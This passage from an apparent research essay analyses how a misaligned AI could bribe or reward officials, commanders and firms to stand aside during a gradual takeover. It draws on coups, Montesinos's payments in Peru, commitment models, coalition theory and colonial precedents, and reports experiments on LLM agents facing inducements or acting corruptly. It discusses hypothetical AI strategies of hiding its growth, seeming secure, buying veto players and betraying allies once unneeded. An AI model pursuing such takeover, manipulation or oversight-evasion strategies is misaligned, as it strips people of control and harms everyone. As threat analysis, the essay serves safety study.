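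If the AI depended on commanders for protection, they could also demand more from it by threatening to withdraw that protection, much as officers threaten governments in Collier and Hoeffler's model. In that model, officers can demand more when the ruler's position is already insecure. An AI that seemed easy to overthrow would therefore face higher demands, which gives it another reason to appear secure.

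### An AI has no rank

Coup plotters are insiders. A colonel can order his battalion to surround a building because his soldiers are used to obeying him, and he may have known the commander of the next battalion since they were cadets. An AI has no rank, so it would have to act through people who do, or through systems that are already part of the chain of command.

An AI involved in a coup would resemble a foreign power that backs one. Powell and Thyne count the 1953 overthrow of Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddeq, as a coup because Iranians carried it out, though they think it probably would not have happened without the CIA's influence. They do not count the 1979 fall of Uganda's ruler, Idi Amin, because the Tanzanian army removed him. By the same reasoning, an AI could take part in a coup only by supporting people inside the state.

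Foreign backers have often found such people, so the lack of rank is not an absolute barrier. But if the attempt fails, the officer may go to prison or be shot, while the AI may still have copies running elsewhere. He would therefore have good reason to be more cautious than the AI, and he could refuse at the last moment.

Coups also force officers to choose quickly. Under Powell and Thyne's definition, a coup attempt is overt and succeeds or fails within about a week. A phased takeover may never be openly announced, so officers may not know that there are two sides to choose between. Singh's theory would then apply mainly in a crisis, such as an attempt to shut the AI down, and only while human officers rather than robots still commanded enough of the armed forces for their choice to matter.

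## What an AI could offer, and how officials and firms respond to private gains

An AI that wanted officials to stand aside would have to offer each of them something they valued and that it could withhold from its opponents. A promise of new missiles might interest a general, but it would do little for a senator worried about her next election. The table lists some likely rewards, inferred from how such benefits work today because there are no known cases of an AI buying acquiescence.

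| Reward | Who would want it | Can the AI keep it from others? | Can the AI take it back? | Would the recipient know what it was for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better advice | Politicians, executives | Yes, by giving others worse answers | Yes, at once | Probably not, since it looks like good service |
| Help with an election | Politicians | Yes, since two rivals can't win the same seat | Not before the next election | He would know about the help but perhaps not the motive |
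| Contracts and profits | Firms | Yes | Only future ones | It would look like ordinary business |
| Higher share prices | Investors, executives, staff | Not from opponents who own shares | Only from all shareholders at once | Rarely |
| New weapons | Commanders | Yes, from other services or countries | Software yes, hardware only if it needs updates or parts | He would probably think only of defence |
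| A larger budget | Commanders | Yes, if legislators agree | At the next budget | He would probably think only of defence |
| Medical treatment | Anyone | Yes, unless someone publishes the method | Continuing care yes, a cure no | Only if the AI set conditions |
| Status, such as a prize or a large following | Anyone | Yes | A following perhaps, a prize rarely | Probably not |

### Which rewards an AI could control

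Advice is the reward that suits an AI best, because the AI can give one minister an excellent answer and another a mediocre one, and can stop at any moment. Restricted access to Agent-5 works this way in AI 2027. But if another company sells advice that is nearly as good, a minister who is cut off can switch to that company.

An AI would find it harder to reward particular people through share prices than through direct payments. An official who owns no shares gets nothing, while a shareholder who votes against the AI still profits if he loses the vote. Suppose a board member's shares would fall by $20 million if the company withdrew its AI. If his vote has a one in ten chance of deciding the matter, voting for withdrawal costs him $2 million on average. If the AI could instead pay him $20 million to vote against withdrawal, voting for it would cost him the full amount, however his colleagues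 voted. A chief executive who could withdraw the AI alone would also expect to bear the full loss on his shares. One advantage of share prices for the AI is that they would fall without anyone having to make a threat.

An AI would need other people's help to provide some rewards. For example, it can argue for a larger air force, but legislators vote on the money, so it would have to persuade them before it had anything to give the air force's commanders. Even then, research on military pay and coups leaves it unclear how much loyalty the money would bring.

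A reward works for longer if the AI can take it back. A minister whose cancer treatment the AI has to adjust every month still needs the AI, while one it has cured may be grateful but no longer depends on it.

A recipient who doesn't know what a reward is for can't deliberately earn it. The AI then has to rely on him valuing the arrangement enough not to disrupt it. If the AI tells him what it wants, he can do more for it, such as warning it about a coming vote, but he also learns something he could report.

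### What Montesinos paid for silence

Peru provides unusually detailed evidence about people who knew what they were selling. Vladimiro Montesinos ran the country's intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s and bribed politicians, judges and the media. He made many of them sign contracts and receipts, and filmed their meetings. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to work out what he paid between 1998 and 2000, when he was trying to get Fujimori elected for a third term.

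| Recipients | Typical monthly payment | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 for a majority in Congress |
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 for all judges |
| Largest television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | Over $3 million for all channels |

The figures for judges are the least certain. The receipts don't show how often Montesinos paid them, and the total includes guesses for 26 judges whose bribes are unknown.

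Television owners were richer than judges, so it may have taken more money to interest them. McMillan and Zoido doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the channels were heavily in debt. They put more weight on how many people Montesinos needed in each group. Fujimori's party had won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, ten short of a majority. Montesinos paid 12 opposition members to change parties and five more to stay in their own parties and inform on their colleagues. With 69 opposition members to choose from, he could usually turn to someone else if one asked for too much. He also needed only three of the five judges on the Supreme Court.

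By contrast, Montesinos needed every widely watched television channel, because any one of them could expose him. Each owner could therefore demand a large part of what he stood to gain from complete control. Veto players who can each stop an AI on their own would be in the same position as these owners.

McMillan and Zoido also argue that television protected democracy in a way that courts and legislatures couldn't. Citizens, like officers in a coup, are safer acting together than alone. Viewers who learn of an abuse from a television report also know that millions of others have heard about it.

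But the prices don't measure danger directly. A bribe lies somewhere between the least the recipient would accept and the most the payer would give for his silence. Politicians were cheap because Montesinos could replace them, but if he had lost them all, he would have lost control of Congress. The institutions also depended on one another. When Baruch Ivcher, the main owner of Channel 2, broadcast reports about torture and Montesinos's income, the government took away his citizenship, and foreigners couldn't legally own a channel. A friendly judge then gave control to minority shareholders who supported Montesinos.

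Ivcher later said he had turned down a $19 million bribe some months earlier. Forcing him out led to demonstrations in Lima and a critical resolution in the US House of Representatives, which helps explain why Montesinos preferred to pay the other owners.

Much of what Montesinos offered wasn't cash. One member of the National Elections Board negotiated jobs for his wife and son and an education in the United States for his daughter, and Montesinos added a first-class plane ticket for her.

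The records contain much less about what it cost to bribe military commanders. Montesinos, a former army officer, had gained influence partly by connecting a discredited army with a president who had no party. Money also flowed from the armed forces to him. McMillan and Zoido list $40.4 million that the defence ministry passed to his intelligence service between 1992 and 2000. Peru is therefore better evidence about buying politicians, judges and the media than about buying generals.

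### The channel that Montesinos left out

The system collapsed less than four months after Fujimori won his third term. On 14 September 2000 an opposition congressman, Fernando Olivera, played a video at a press conference of Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, to change sides. The price was $15,000 a month. How the tape left Montesinos's office is still unknown.

Channel N, a small cable channel that Montesinos had not bribed, showed the tape again and again. Montesinos warned the owners of the other channels that they would fall with him, but they soon broadcast the tape too. Kouri said the money was a personal loan, but probably few people believed him. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax. Montesinos had plastic surgery and hid in Venezuela, but was later jailed in Peru. More than 1,400 Peruvians faced criminal charges over their links with him.

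Montesinos had filmed the meetings partly to protect himself. He could use the recordings to expose anyone who betrayed him, or Fujimori if the president tried to dismiss him. The recordings also gave his opponents proof of what many Peruvians already suspected.

His prices therefore show whose silence he thought mattered, and he misjudged at least one outlet, Channel N, which had only tens of thousands of viewers. Montesinos dismissed its owner, the newspaper El Comercio, because it printed 80,000 copies while Channel 4 reached two million people. He may also have been unable to bribe El Comercio's owners, who valued its reputation highly. Channel N made the story too well known for the large channels to ignore.

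An AI that chose whom to reward by rank or audience could make the same mistake. A junior engineer with convincing evidence might be more dangerous to it than a minister, as long as someone was willing to publish the evidence.

### Donors get better meetings

Private gains can also influence officials when nobody proposes a bargain. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) tested whether members of the US Congress and their staff give more attention to campaign donors.

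In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members about a bill to ban a chemical. The offices belonged to every representative from one party who had not yet signed on as a cosponsor. Everyone who wanted to attend had donated to campaigns. Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into groups of three with similar representatives and randomly chose one office in each group to receive an email describing the visitors as "local campaign donors". The other two received almost the same email about "local constituents". Neither version claimed that the visitors had given money to that particular representative.

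| Most senior person who met the group | 127 offices told "constituents" | 64 offices told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official, including the deputy chief of staff and legislative director | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The two groups of offices were about equally likely to arrange a meeting, but donors met a senior official more than three times as often, at 12 of 64 offices compared with 7 of 127 for constituents. These numbers are small, but a difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The result for members of Congress alone is weaker, since chance would produce it about 7 per cent of the time.

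The experiment measured access to meetings and provides almost no evidence about whether donors got the policy they wanted. Only nine representatives, an equal share of each group, cosponsored the bill during the study, and Congress never voted on it. The experiment also doesn't show why staff favored donors. They may have hoped for donations, or they may have assumed that donors knew or cared more about the bill.

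In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez tested how municipalities in five states handled requests for public records and found no such advantage for donors. The two results may be compatible, because the law requires officials to answer these requests, whereas a congressman can choose whom to meet.

An AI that officials already consult every day doesn't need to buy a meeting, but it would need them to leave it running. Kalla and Broockman could not measure whether officials would do anything like that. Their result may still matter for acquiescence, because senior officials have little time, and meetings with people who profit from an AI leave less of it for the AI's critics. An official who rarely hears a warning may never face a decision about whether to act on it.

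### What AI firms have done with their own products

The AI industry is already creating powerful people who depend on it, although no AI chose them. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, an interview about autocracies, Kaire (2026) points to China, where the government promotes AI firms that share Xi Jinping's priorities and disciplines more independent entrepreneurs. Founders who owe their success to Xi could become a new base of support for him, making him less dependent on established elites. Kaire adds that we don't yet know how far this goes.

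In this case the ruler hands out the rewards, and AI is only the source of the wealth. A misaligned AI that tried to win over such founders would have to compete with the ruler, who could ruin them.

Governments elsewhere can threaten these private gains too. After the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, an official told Axios's *Behind the Curtain* that the controls had been effective in making Anthropic work with the administration. An executive who wants to protect his company's profits may therefore switch an AI off if keeping it on would cost more.

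Investors usually gain more if deployment continues. In November 2026 a Fortune headline described the trading firm Jane Street as "poised" for a $35 billion windfall from Anthropic shares sold in the bankruptcy of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Employees with shares, suppliers, and politicians who receive the industry's donations also gain.

Even so, people with large stakes in AI have sometimes chosen to delay it. Axios reported that OpenAI held back its model Sol while it consulted the government, though Axios put the word "voluntary" in quotation marks. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. The same month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for AI companies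 to coordinate on a slower pace.

These cases show that a large financial stake doesn't always stop executives from acting on a warning about their own products, at least when the warning is clear and comes from their own tests. No AI was trying to buy their consent, so the cases don't show how the same executives would respond to an AI that offered each of them something personally.

Caution can also be profitable, because a model that ignores its limits could bring lawsuits and drive customers away. An industry-wide slowdown would cost a company less than slowing down alone, since its rivals couldn't use the delay to overtake it. A company would find it harder to withdraw a system that already earns most of its income than to postpone a new one, because customers would lose something they relied on and the company would lose money at once.

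### Inducements between people and AI agents

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a language model would offer an official or executive a private gain for leaving it on. Two experiments from 2026 come closer by putting models in positions of trust, where they could accept inducements or commit abuses. How models behave in such positions matters because companies and governments may use AI systems for some of their monitoring, and those systems would then be among those able to stop a misaligned AI.

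In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) had twelve versions of language models, including configurations of OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models, act as an auditor checking a fictional manufacturer's accounts. In one case, management had set aside $850,000 for customers who might not pay, while the audit team expected about $1.9 million to $2 million. After making its own estimate, the model received a message that someone disagreed, with no new evidence.

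The objection came from various people, including the partner in charge of the audit and the client's finance chief. In some messages, these two also hinted at career opportunities. The partner mentioned the model was the front runner for promotion, and the finance chief said the company was impressed with the model's work and would soon be hiring. For comparison, other messages contained an irrelevant remark of similar length.

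The hints made the models less compliant. Compared with the irrelevant remarks, they reduced the models' movement towards the objector's view by an average of 5.8 per cent of the gap between management's figure and the audit team's. Models given a hint were also 41 percentage points more likely to refer the matter to someone senior, and 59 points more likely to mention a threat to their independence. The OpenAI and Anthropic models almost always described the client's hint of a job as a threat, but did so much less often for the hint of a promotion.

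Part of the effect may come from flattery, because both hints praised the model's work. An earlier message that praised the work without mentioning a career also made models less willing to change their estimates. A job is an odd inducement for software, and more computing power or protection from being replaced might be closer to what a misaligned AI would want, but Wang didn't test either. The hints were also not explicit offers.

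The same models were often less firm when nobody offered them anything. An unsupported objection from the audit partner changed at least some estimates in all twelve versions. For an AI that monitors other AIs, false claims of authority may therefore be more dangerous than bribes.

In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) simulated governments in which 21 to 28 AI agents played institutions such as a treasury, a parliament and a supreme court. Another language model searched the transcripts for corruption. The three forms of government, labelled communist, socialist and federal, were stylised and not models of real countries.

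The share of runs with at least one case of what Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru call core corruption varied widely by model and government. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was zero under the socialist government, 10 per cent under the communist one and 60 per cent under the federal one. For GPT-5 mini, the figures were 30, 75 and 42 per cent. One small Qwen model reached 100 per cent under all three. Each figure comes from only eight to twelve runs, so a single run can change it by about ten percentage points.

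Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the form of government mattered more than the choice of model, except for models that were corrupt almost every time. Their own figures make this doubtful. Under the communist government, even excluding the models that reached 100 per cent, core corruption ranged from 10 per cent for Claude to 90 per cent for another Qwen model. This 80-point difference is larger than the difference between governments for any single model.

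Core corruption also combines bribery with seven other offences, including fraud and favouritism, so the rates don't show how often one agent bribed another or whether agents accepted the bribes they were offered.

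## Whether the promised rewards can be believed

If an official expects an AI to stop paying him, or to get rid of him, once it can manage without him, he should refuse its offers while it still needs him. If everyone the AI needs reasons this way, it will win over nobody, however much it promises.

Suppose an AI pays a minister $1 million at the start of each year for three years, then removes him at the end of the third because machines can now do what it needed him for. To him, being removed is as bad as losing $50 million. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, the payments are worth $2.71 million to him now, and the removal is as bad as losing about $36.5 million now. He should refuse the offer if refusing would prevent the takeover.

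Human rulers face the same commitment problem. Ministers and generals have often helped a man take power knowing that he might later discard them, which raises the question of why they trusted him.

### How rulers gain their allies' trust

In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, the economist Myerson (2008) imagines an island that provides a steady income to whoever rules it. Challengers arrive at random, and the ruler needs captains to fight them. Fighting is costly, so captains fight only if they expect the ruler to pay them afterwards. No outside court can make him pay, so the captains can punish him only by staying away from the next battle.

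How well this threat works depends on whether the captains talk to one another. Myerson calls a ruler absolute if he deals with each captain separately and no captain learns how he treats the rest. Such a ruler can cheat one captain and lose only that captain's support. The others therefore have to worry that he has secretly cut his army, which would make the next battle more dangerous for them. Myerson proves that an absolute ruler would always do better if he could commit to keeping more captains than they would otherwise believe he will keep.

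The remedy is a court, where the leading supporters meet regularly. If the ruler cheats one of them, the rest hear about it and can all abandon him. Even a courtier's unexplained absence can warn the others. Giving his supporters this means of bringing him down makes the ruler stronger. Myerson cites the political scientist Milan Svolik, who found in 2006 that leaders' vulnerability to their inner circle may be the main influence on how long authoritarian regimes last.

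An AI that advised every minister and general in private would be in the same position as the absolute ruler. Dealing with them privately would help it control what each person expected the others to do, but would also make its promises harder to believe. It could gain credibility by letting its beneficiaries discuss its promises with each other, but each would then learn who else was involved.

### Promises are most credible from a ruler under threat

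Myerson's model also shows how much a ruler with a simple court can credibly promise. If he cheats, he keeps the island's whole income until the next challenger arrives and then loses, because nobody fights for him. If he pays, he keeps less each year but has a good chance of staying in power. Comparing the two gives the largest share of his income that he can credibly promise to all his captains together:

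λp / (λ + δ)

Here λ is the expected number of challengers per year, p is his chance of beating each one with his captains' help, and δ is the rate at which he discounts future income. The table assumes that p is 90 per cent and δ is 10 per cent a year.

| How often a challenger arrives, on average | Largest credible share of income |
|---|---|
| Every 2 years | 75% |
| Every 10 years | 45% |
| Every 100 years | 8% |
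| Never | 0% |

A ruler who expects no more challengers can't credibly promise his captains anything, because he will never need them again. An AI that has completed a takeover is in the same position. A takeover is irreversible by definition, so it is not complete while supporters could still bring the AI down, and the AI could keep its promises fully credible only by leaving the takeover unfinished.

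If people expect the AI to stop paying them once it no longer needs their help, bargains made much earlier can fail. Suppose everyone knew which attempt to shut the AI down would be the last one it needed human help to resist. Nobody would believe a promise to pay them afterwards, so nobody would help. The AI would then have no reason to reward people for helping it resist the attempt before that, and the same reasoning would apply all the way back to the present. In practice nobody knows the date, and a supporter can reasonably hope for a few more years of payment. The AI would therefore benefit from seeming to depend on people for longer than it did.

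### What security an AI could give

The simplest way to reassure an official is to pay him in advance, but he then has no further reason to help, so the AI bears the risk of being cheated. For this reason, Myerson finds that only pay expected after a battle can motivate a captain to fight. In his model, a ruler without a court can instead use advance payment to show a new captain that he isn't hiring more people than he will want to keep. The payment has to equal what the captain would expect to earn before the next challenger arrives, so a more secure ruler has to pay more up front. For a captain who earns $1 million a year, the payment is $10 million if challengers come once a decade and $100 million if they come once a century.

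An independent party, such as a foreign bank, could instead hold the official's reward and release it on agreed dates. This protects him only while the bank and the courts that enforce the agreement remain outside the AI's control. Money is also poor protection against an AI that might later run the economy where he hopes to spend it.

Rulers also rely on reputation. Myerson traces this idea to the ancient Greek writer Xenophon, who attributed the success of the Persian king Cyrus to his reputation for rewarding his captains generously after victory. An AI could build a long record of kept promises within months, because it deals with so many people. But it would have built that record while it still needed them, when even a misaligned AI would keep its word. Its reputation would be more reliable if it had taken over one country and still needed officials in others, because they could see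 how it treated its first allies. It would lose that reason to treat its allies well once it no longer needed anyone. In the AI Futures Project's story about competing AIs, the regimes that sheltered an AI realise too late that it has betrayed them.

Unlike a human ruler, an AI might be open to inspection. If engineers could prove that it would keep paying its supporters after it no longer needed them, that would solve the commitment problem. Nobody can prove this about today's most capable systems. An inspection thorough enough to prove it would probably also reveal the AI's other goals, which a misaligned AI would usually prefer to hide.

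The AI might offer to build the inspection tools itself. Commenters discussed this possibility under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo 2025), a repost on the discussion site LessWrong of a critique of AI 2027 by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. One of them, Thane Ruthenis, argued that people can't make a genuine deal with a superintelligence because they can neither enforce it nor check that it is real. Ruthenis wrote that any tools the AI supplied would contain hidden flaws, even if they came with mathematical proofs, because the AI could exploit errors in the proof-checking software or in people's understanding of what the tools do. This objection is strong if the AI is far cleverer than its inspectors. It applies less to an AI at the start of a phased takeover, which might be no better at hiding flaws than people are at finding them.

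### Why the weaker parties may fail to unite

People who don't trust the AI may trust one another even less. In 2008, the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin published a model of how coalitions form when nobody can enforce agreements. In one example, three players have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, and any group with more than half the total strength can remove everyone else.

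Suppose a minister has 3 units of power, a general has 4 and an AI has 5. Any two of them hold a majority of the 12 units and could remove the third, but the stronger of the two could then remove the weaker. For example, if the minister and the general removed the AI, the general would hold 4 of the remaining 7 units and could then remove the minister. The weaker member of each pair can foresee this and refuses to join, so all three stay.

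Now suppose the AI's strength is growing. Once it passes 7, the AI has more than half of the total and can remove both of the others. Until then, the minister and the general have a majority between them, but the minister has nothing to gain by using it, because the general would remove him afterwards. If he waits, the AI will remove him instead, so he loses either way and prefers to lose later. The general would act at once, but he can't win without the minister.

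The general could solve the problem by reducing his own strength from 4 to 3. He and the minister would then have six units to the AI's five, and after they removed the AI, neither would have a majority over the other, so both would be safe. This works only while the AI's strength is below 6, so the general has less time to make this concession than the two would have to act with their current combined strength of 7.

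In a country with working courts, a minister doesn't usually fear that a general will remove him, and the two can cooperate against an AI without first disarming. The danger is greater in a dictatorship, or between countries such as the United States and China, where each may worry that weakening its own AI programme would leave the other dominant. The example also assumes that everybody knows how strong the AI is. If it could hide its growth, the minister and the general might not realise they had a deadline.

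Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, include the breakdown of the supporting coalition among the internal threats that dictators face. They explain that dictators often appoint loyalists to posts that require competence because they are trying to survive such threats. Human rulers therefore govern worse in order to be more secure. An AI that could do the skilled work itself could appoint loyal but mediocre people with much less harm to the quality of its government.

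### Why people might accept anyway

In the example where the minister should refuse $1 million a year, he is certain that the AI would remove him, gives a fair amount of weight to the future and believes that refusing would prevent the takeover. Many people would doubt at least one of these things. The table shows how likely he must think it is that refusing would prevent the takeover for him to turn the money down.

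| How likely he thinks the AI is to remove him | What a dollar next year is worth to him today | Chance of success at which he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 90 cents | 7% or more |
| Certain | 50 cents | 28% or more |
| 20% | 90 cents | 37% or more |
| 20% | 50 cents | He always accepts |

In selectorate theory, patient supporters accept smaller payments because they value the payments still to come. If they expect betrayal, patience makes them harder to win over, because they also care more about what happens after the payments stop. An AI that planned to break its promises would therefore find it easier to recruit an official who needed money this year, or who was old enough not to worry much about the next decade.

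Committees make it easier to believe that refusing is pointless. Suppose the AI needs approval from six of ten members, and each of the other nine independently has an 80 per cent chance of accepting. One member's refusal then changes the result only if exactly five of the others accept, which happens less than 7 per cent of the time. That is just below the threshold in the table's first row, so even a patient member who is certain that the AI will betray him accepts. All ten may accept even though each would prefer the AI to fail. If he thought each of the others had only a 50 per cent chance of accepting, his refusal would matter about a quarter of the time, and he would refuse.

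Someone offered a reward might also help because he fears that the takeover will go ahead without him, in which case he would lose the payments and may be among the first people the AI removes. A person who can stop the AI alone doesn't have this reason to help, because he knows that refusing will stop the takeover. If he doesn't believe the AI's promise, the AI would have to pay him more than $36.5 million before turning on him to win him over.

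Some recipients may expect the AI to keep its word because the rewards would cost it so little. A thousand pensions of $1 million a year come to $1 billion, a tiny sum for an AI that controlled the world economy. A commenter on *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment Through AI* argues that standard models of war rarely predict fighting as the normal state of affairs, even between parties with unequal power and different goals. In those models, however, the parties usually avoid war because fighting damages both. An AI that could easily remove its former allies would avoid little damage by sparing them, and a small risk that they might cause trouble could matter more to it than the small cost of their pensions.

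Other recipients don't know that they are dealing with a misaligned AI, so they see no promise to doubt. In the discussion of Buterin's critique, Tom Davidson, who worked on Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, suggested that an AI company's staff could check whether their AI is misaligned by asking it for the 50 most promising ways to defend people against dangerous technology and asking human experts for a separate list. If the experts thought of something excellent that the AI had left out, the staff would have some evidence that the AI was holding back.

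Kokotajlo doubted that this would be enough. He compared the staff with members of the public today who think that OpenAI should do more to prevent a concentration of power. Outside experts could easily list reforms the company has not adopted, but few people treat the omissions as proof of bad intentions. He wrote that some of the staff would conclude that the AI was evil but would be unable to convince enough of their colleagues. Lukas Finnveden, who also worked on the Forethought report, replied that a company's staff have much more power over their own AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be true if everyone at the company distrusted the AI, but he was imagining a company whose leaders trusted it. The disagreement was largely about whether the leaders would come to distrust the AI in time.

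### Whether people could make the AI a better offer

The same discussion considered whether people could reward AIs for siding with them. Finnveden expected that several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one to oppose them, would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and share the proceeds. Davidson asked why an AI would side with the other AIs rather than with a group of people, when people could openly offer to reward it for defecting and a single defector could expose all the rest.

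Another commenter, GideonF, gave the example of an AI that might help people defeat two others in exchange for 80 per cent of the resources in the reachable universe. An equal division among the three AIs would give it only a third. Suppose the AI thinks a joint takeover has a 90 per cent chance of success, so that siding with the other AIs is worth 30 per cent of those resources on average. The human offer is then better if the AI thinks there is more than a 37.5 per cent chance that people will both win and keep their promise.

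Davidson thought that people could more easily make their offers credible because they could use legal institutions they were already committed to. AIs planning a takeover would be lying and breaking the law, which would give each of them reason to doubt the others. He compared them to revolutionaries who turn on one another after destroying the rule of law. He also pointed out that an AI might be content with a small share if additional resources mattered less and less to it, and that a few people could make the offer without all of humanity agreeing.

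Finnveden favoured making such offers but did not expect them to prevent a takeover reliably. Even if a large offer would work, he put the chance that people would make it at less than 50 per cent. He thought a serious offer would probably need a government behind it, because a few individuals could hardly give an AI weapons to defend its share or legal rights that later governments would be unlikely to reverse. The AIs might not rely on one another's promises, since they could arrange for each to keep some power over the others after the takeover. Davidson conceded that AIs might be more willing than people to make such arrangements.

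People would also have to know which AI to believe. Finnveden argued that once AIs reached some level of capability, people could no longer judge competing claims about which systems were misaligned. Davidson thought that some evidence would remain easy to understand, such as proof that an AI had tried to copy itself out of the company's computers. An AI informer could point people to such evidence, but it could also fabricate evidence to get rid of a rival.

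Davidson's case for offers from humans is strongest early on, while courts and governments still work and people can check much of what an informer tells them. The officials and executives a misaligned AI would have most reason to reward are also well placed to make a counter-offer then. If they keep accepting the AI's benefits until it also controls the courts, they lose the advantage Davidson describes.

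### Allies of the conquistadors

Some historical evidence comes from people who had to decide whether to trust a dangerous newcomer. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) examines the early sixteenth-century conquests by Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque around the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo argues that small forces with only moderately better technology won partly by exploiting local divisions, and that an AI might not need overwhelming power either.

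Kokotajlo chose the cases because the conquerors succeeded. In a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he explains that he started with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be a similar story from the same period, and found Afonso after about 20 minutes of searching. In his essay, he denies cherry-picking, since three such victories by people from one small region are unlikely to be a coincidence, and says that the conquistadors did not have many failures. But when asked about this in the talk, he estimated that between half a dozen and a dozen other expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He warns that he isn't a historian. The cases can show that local leaders sometimes accept an outsider's promises, but not how often they refuse.

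Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. The people of Tlaxcala, a city hostile to the Aztecs, first fought him and then became his allies, and their warriors went with him to the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. In 1520 its people rose against him, and he escaped with heavy losses to Tlaxcala. His survival then depended largely on the Tlaxcalans, who could have destroyed his weakened force but instead renewed the alliance. Kokotajlo estimates that by the final assault on Tenochtitlan in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors.

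The Spanish later broke their treaties and took control of the whole region, including their allies' territory. Tlaxcala lost its independence but still received part of what an ally might have hoped for. According to a comment on Kokotajlo's talk, it kept a favoured status and received better treatment than its neighbours. The commenter also notes that the Spanish left many other native rulers in place at first, because they didn't speak the local languages and needed existing systems for collecting tribute and organising labour.

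The Tlaxcalans' choice may have been reasonable even if they suspected what would happen. Refusing would have left them facing the Aztecs, and another city might have accepted Cortés's offer. They also couldn't have foreseen how the balance of power would change. Smallpox was spreading through Mexico during the war, and one reply to Kokotajlo's essay tentatively suggests that it later allowed the Spanish to betray their allies. If so, the Tlaxcalans made their deal before power shifted heavily against them, as officials would if they made a deal with an AI before it could replace them.

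In Peru, Pizarro's men ruled through a local emperor, Manco Inca, who helped them until he escaped and led a revolt. His forces destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but couldn't retake the capital, and his followers gradually lost heart. By the time he understood his position, he could still do the Spanish serious damage, but they were too well established for him to remove.

### The general who stood aside at Plassey

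The bargain behind the Battle of Plassey, fought in Bengal in 1757, is closer to the one an AI would want with a commander. The English East India Company, a trading business with its own soldiers, was fighting the local ruler, Nawab Siraj ud-Daulah. The nawab's general, Mir Jafar, had secretly agreed with the Company's commander, Robert Clive, to let the nawab lose in return for the throne. The Jagat Seths, a banking family with great influence at court, supported the plot. Mir Jafar kept his troops out of most of the fighting, and the much smaller British force won.

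The Company kept its promise and made Mir Jafar nawab. The victory brought the Company about £2.5 million and Clive himself another £234,000. But Mir Jafar struggled to pay what he owed, and in 1760 the Company replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who offered better terms. The Company still needed a nawab, but it could easily find another, as selectorate theory would predict. In 1763 Mir Qasim went to war with the Company, which then restored Mir Jafar. The same year Mir Qasim had the two leading Jagat Seth bankers killed.

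In 1757 Mir Jafar could see what a trading company was offering him, but he had little reason to expect that it would end up governing Bengal. A minister dealing with a helpful AI might also fail to foresee what it would become, and he would have even less to go on, since people in Mir Jafar's time had at least seen foreign conquerors.

Some allies do much better. In 1644 the Chinese general Wu Sangui let a Manchu army through the Great Wall and helped it defeat the rebels who had captured Beijing. The new Qing dynasty gave him a princely title and eventually control of much of the south-west. The dynasty didn't try to take back his territory until 1673, when it was far more secure. He rebelled and lost, but by then he had held his reward for almost thirty years, which many officials would consider long enough.

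### How an AI would differ from a conqueror

All these conquerors still needed local people after they had won. Spain could not have replaced the farmers, miners and tax collectors of Mexico, and the Company relied on Bengali revenue and Indian soldiers. Former allies therefore kept some bargaining power, which may partly explain Tlaxcala's favoured status. An AI with enough robots would not need people in this way.

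The conquerors also answered to authorities in Spain. Cortés's expedition was illegal, and a Spanish governor sent a force to arrest him. An ally whom a conquistador had cheated could at least try to complain to those authorities, much as Myerson's captains can complain to the rest of the court. A misaligned AI that had completed a takeover would have no superior for anyone to complain to.

The allies risked less, too. Mir Jafar lost a throne, but an official who helps a misaligned AI may die, along with his family and everyone else. If he understands this, he is probably less willing to accept than the comparison with Mir Jafar suggests. The Tlaxcalans also had to choose between two dangerous powers, while an official today can often refuse an AI without strengthening an enemy. If he can't, because a rival country is close behind, his situation is more like theirs.

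*Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* points out that comparisons with Cortés also rest on assumptions that may be false. One is that competing AIs will emerge. Another is that some of them will expect to weaken relative to the rest, which would give them a reason to act early, before winning over many people.

Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover might look like a war between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers. That group wins, and by the end the advisers have become the real rulers, using the people who obey them to suppress those who don't. The winners would have fought for their own cause, so the AI would not have needed to promise them anything.

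## Exposure of the arrangement and the power of the mass public

An AI that rewards more people has fewer opponents, but everyone who knows about the arrangement could reveal it. If exposure would harm the AI as much as a shutdown, it should make someone an open offer only if he is more likely to stop the AI if unrewarded than to reveal the arrangement if rewarded. This would usually be true of a data-centre operator who can cut the power, but usually not of an ordinary soldier.

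The offer itself is risky, because anyone who refuses it still knows about it and has no reward to lose by going to the police.

### How quickly secrets leak

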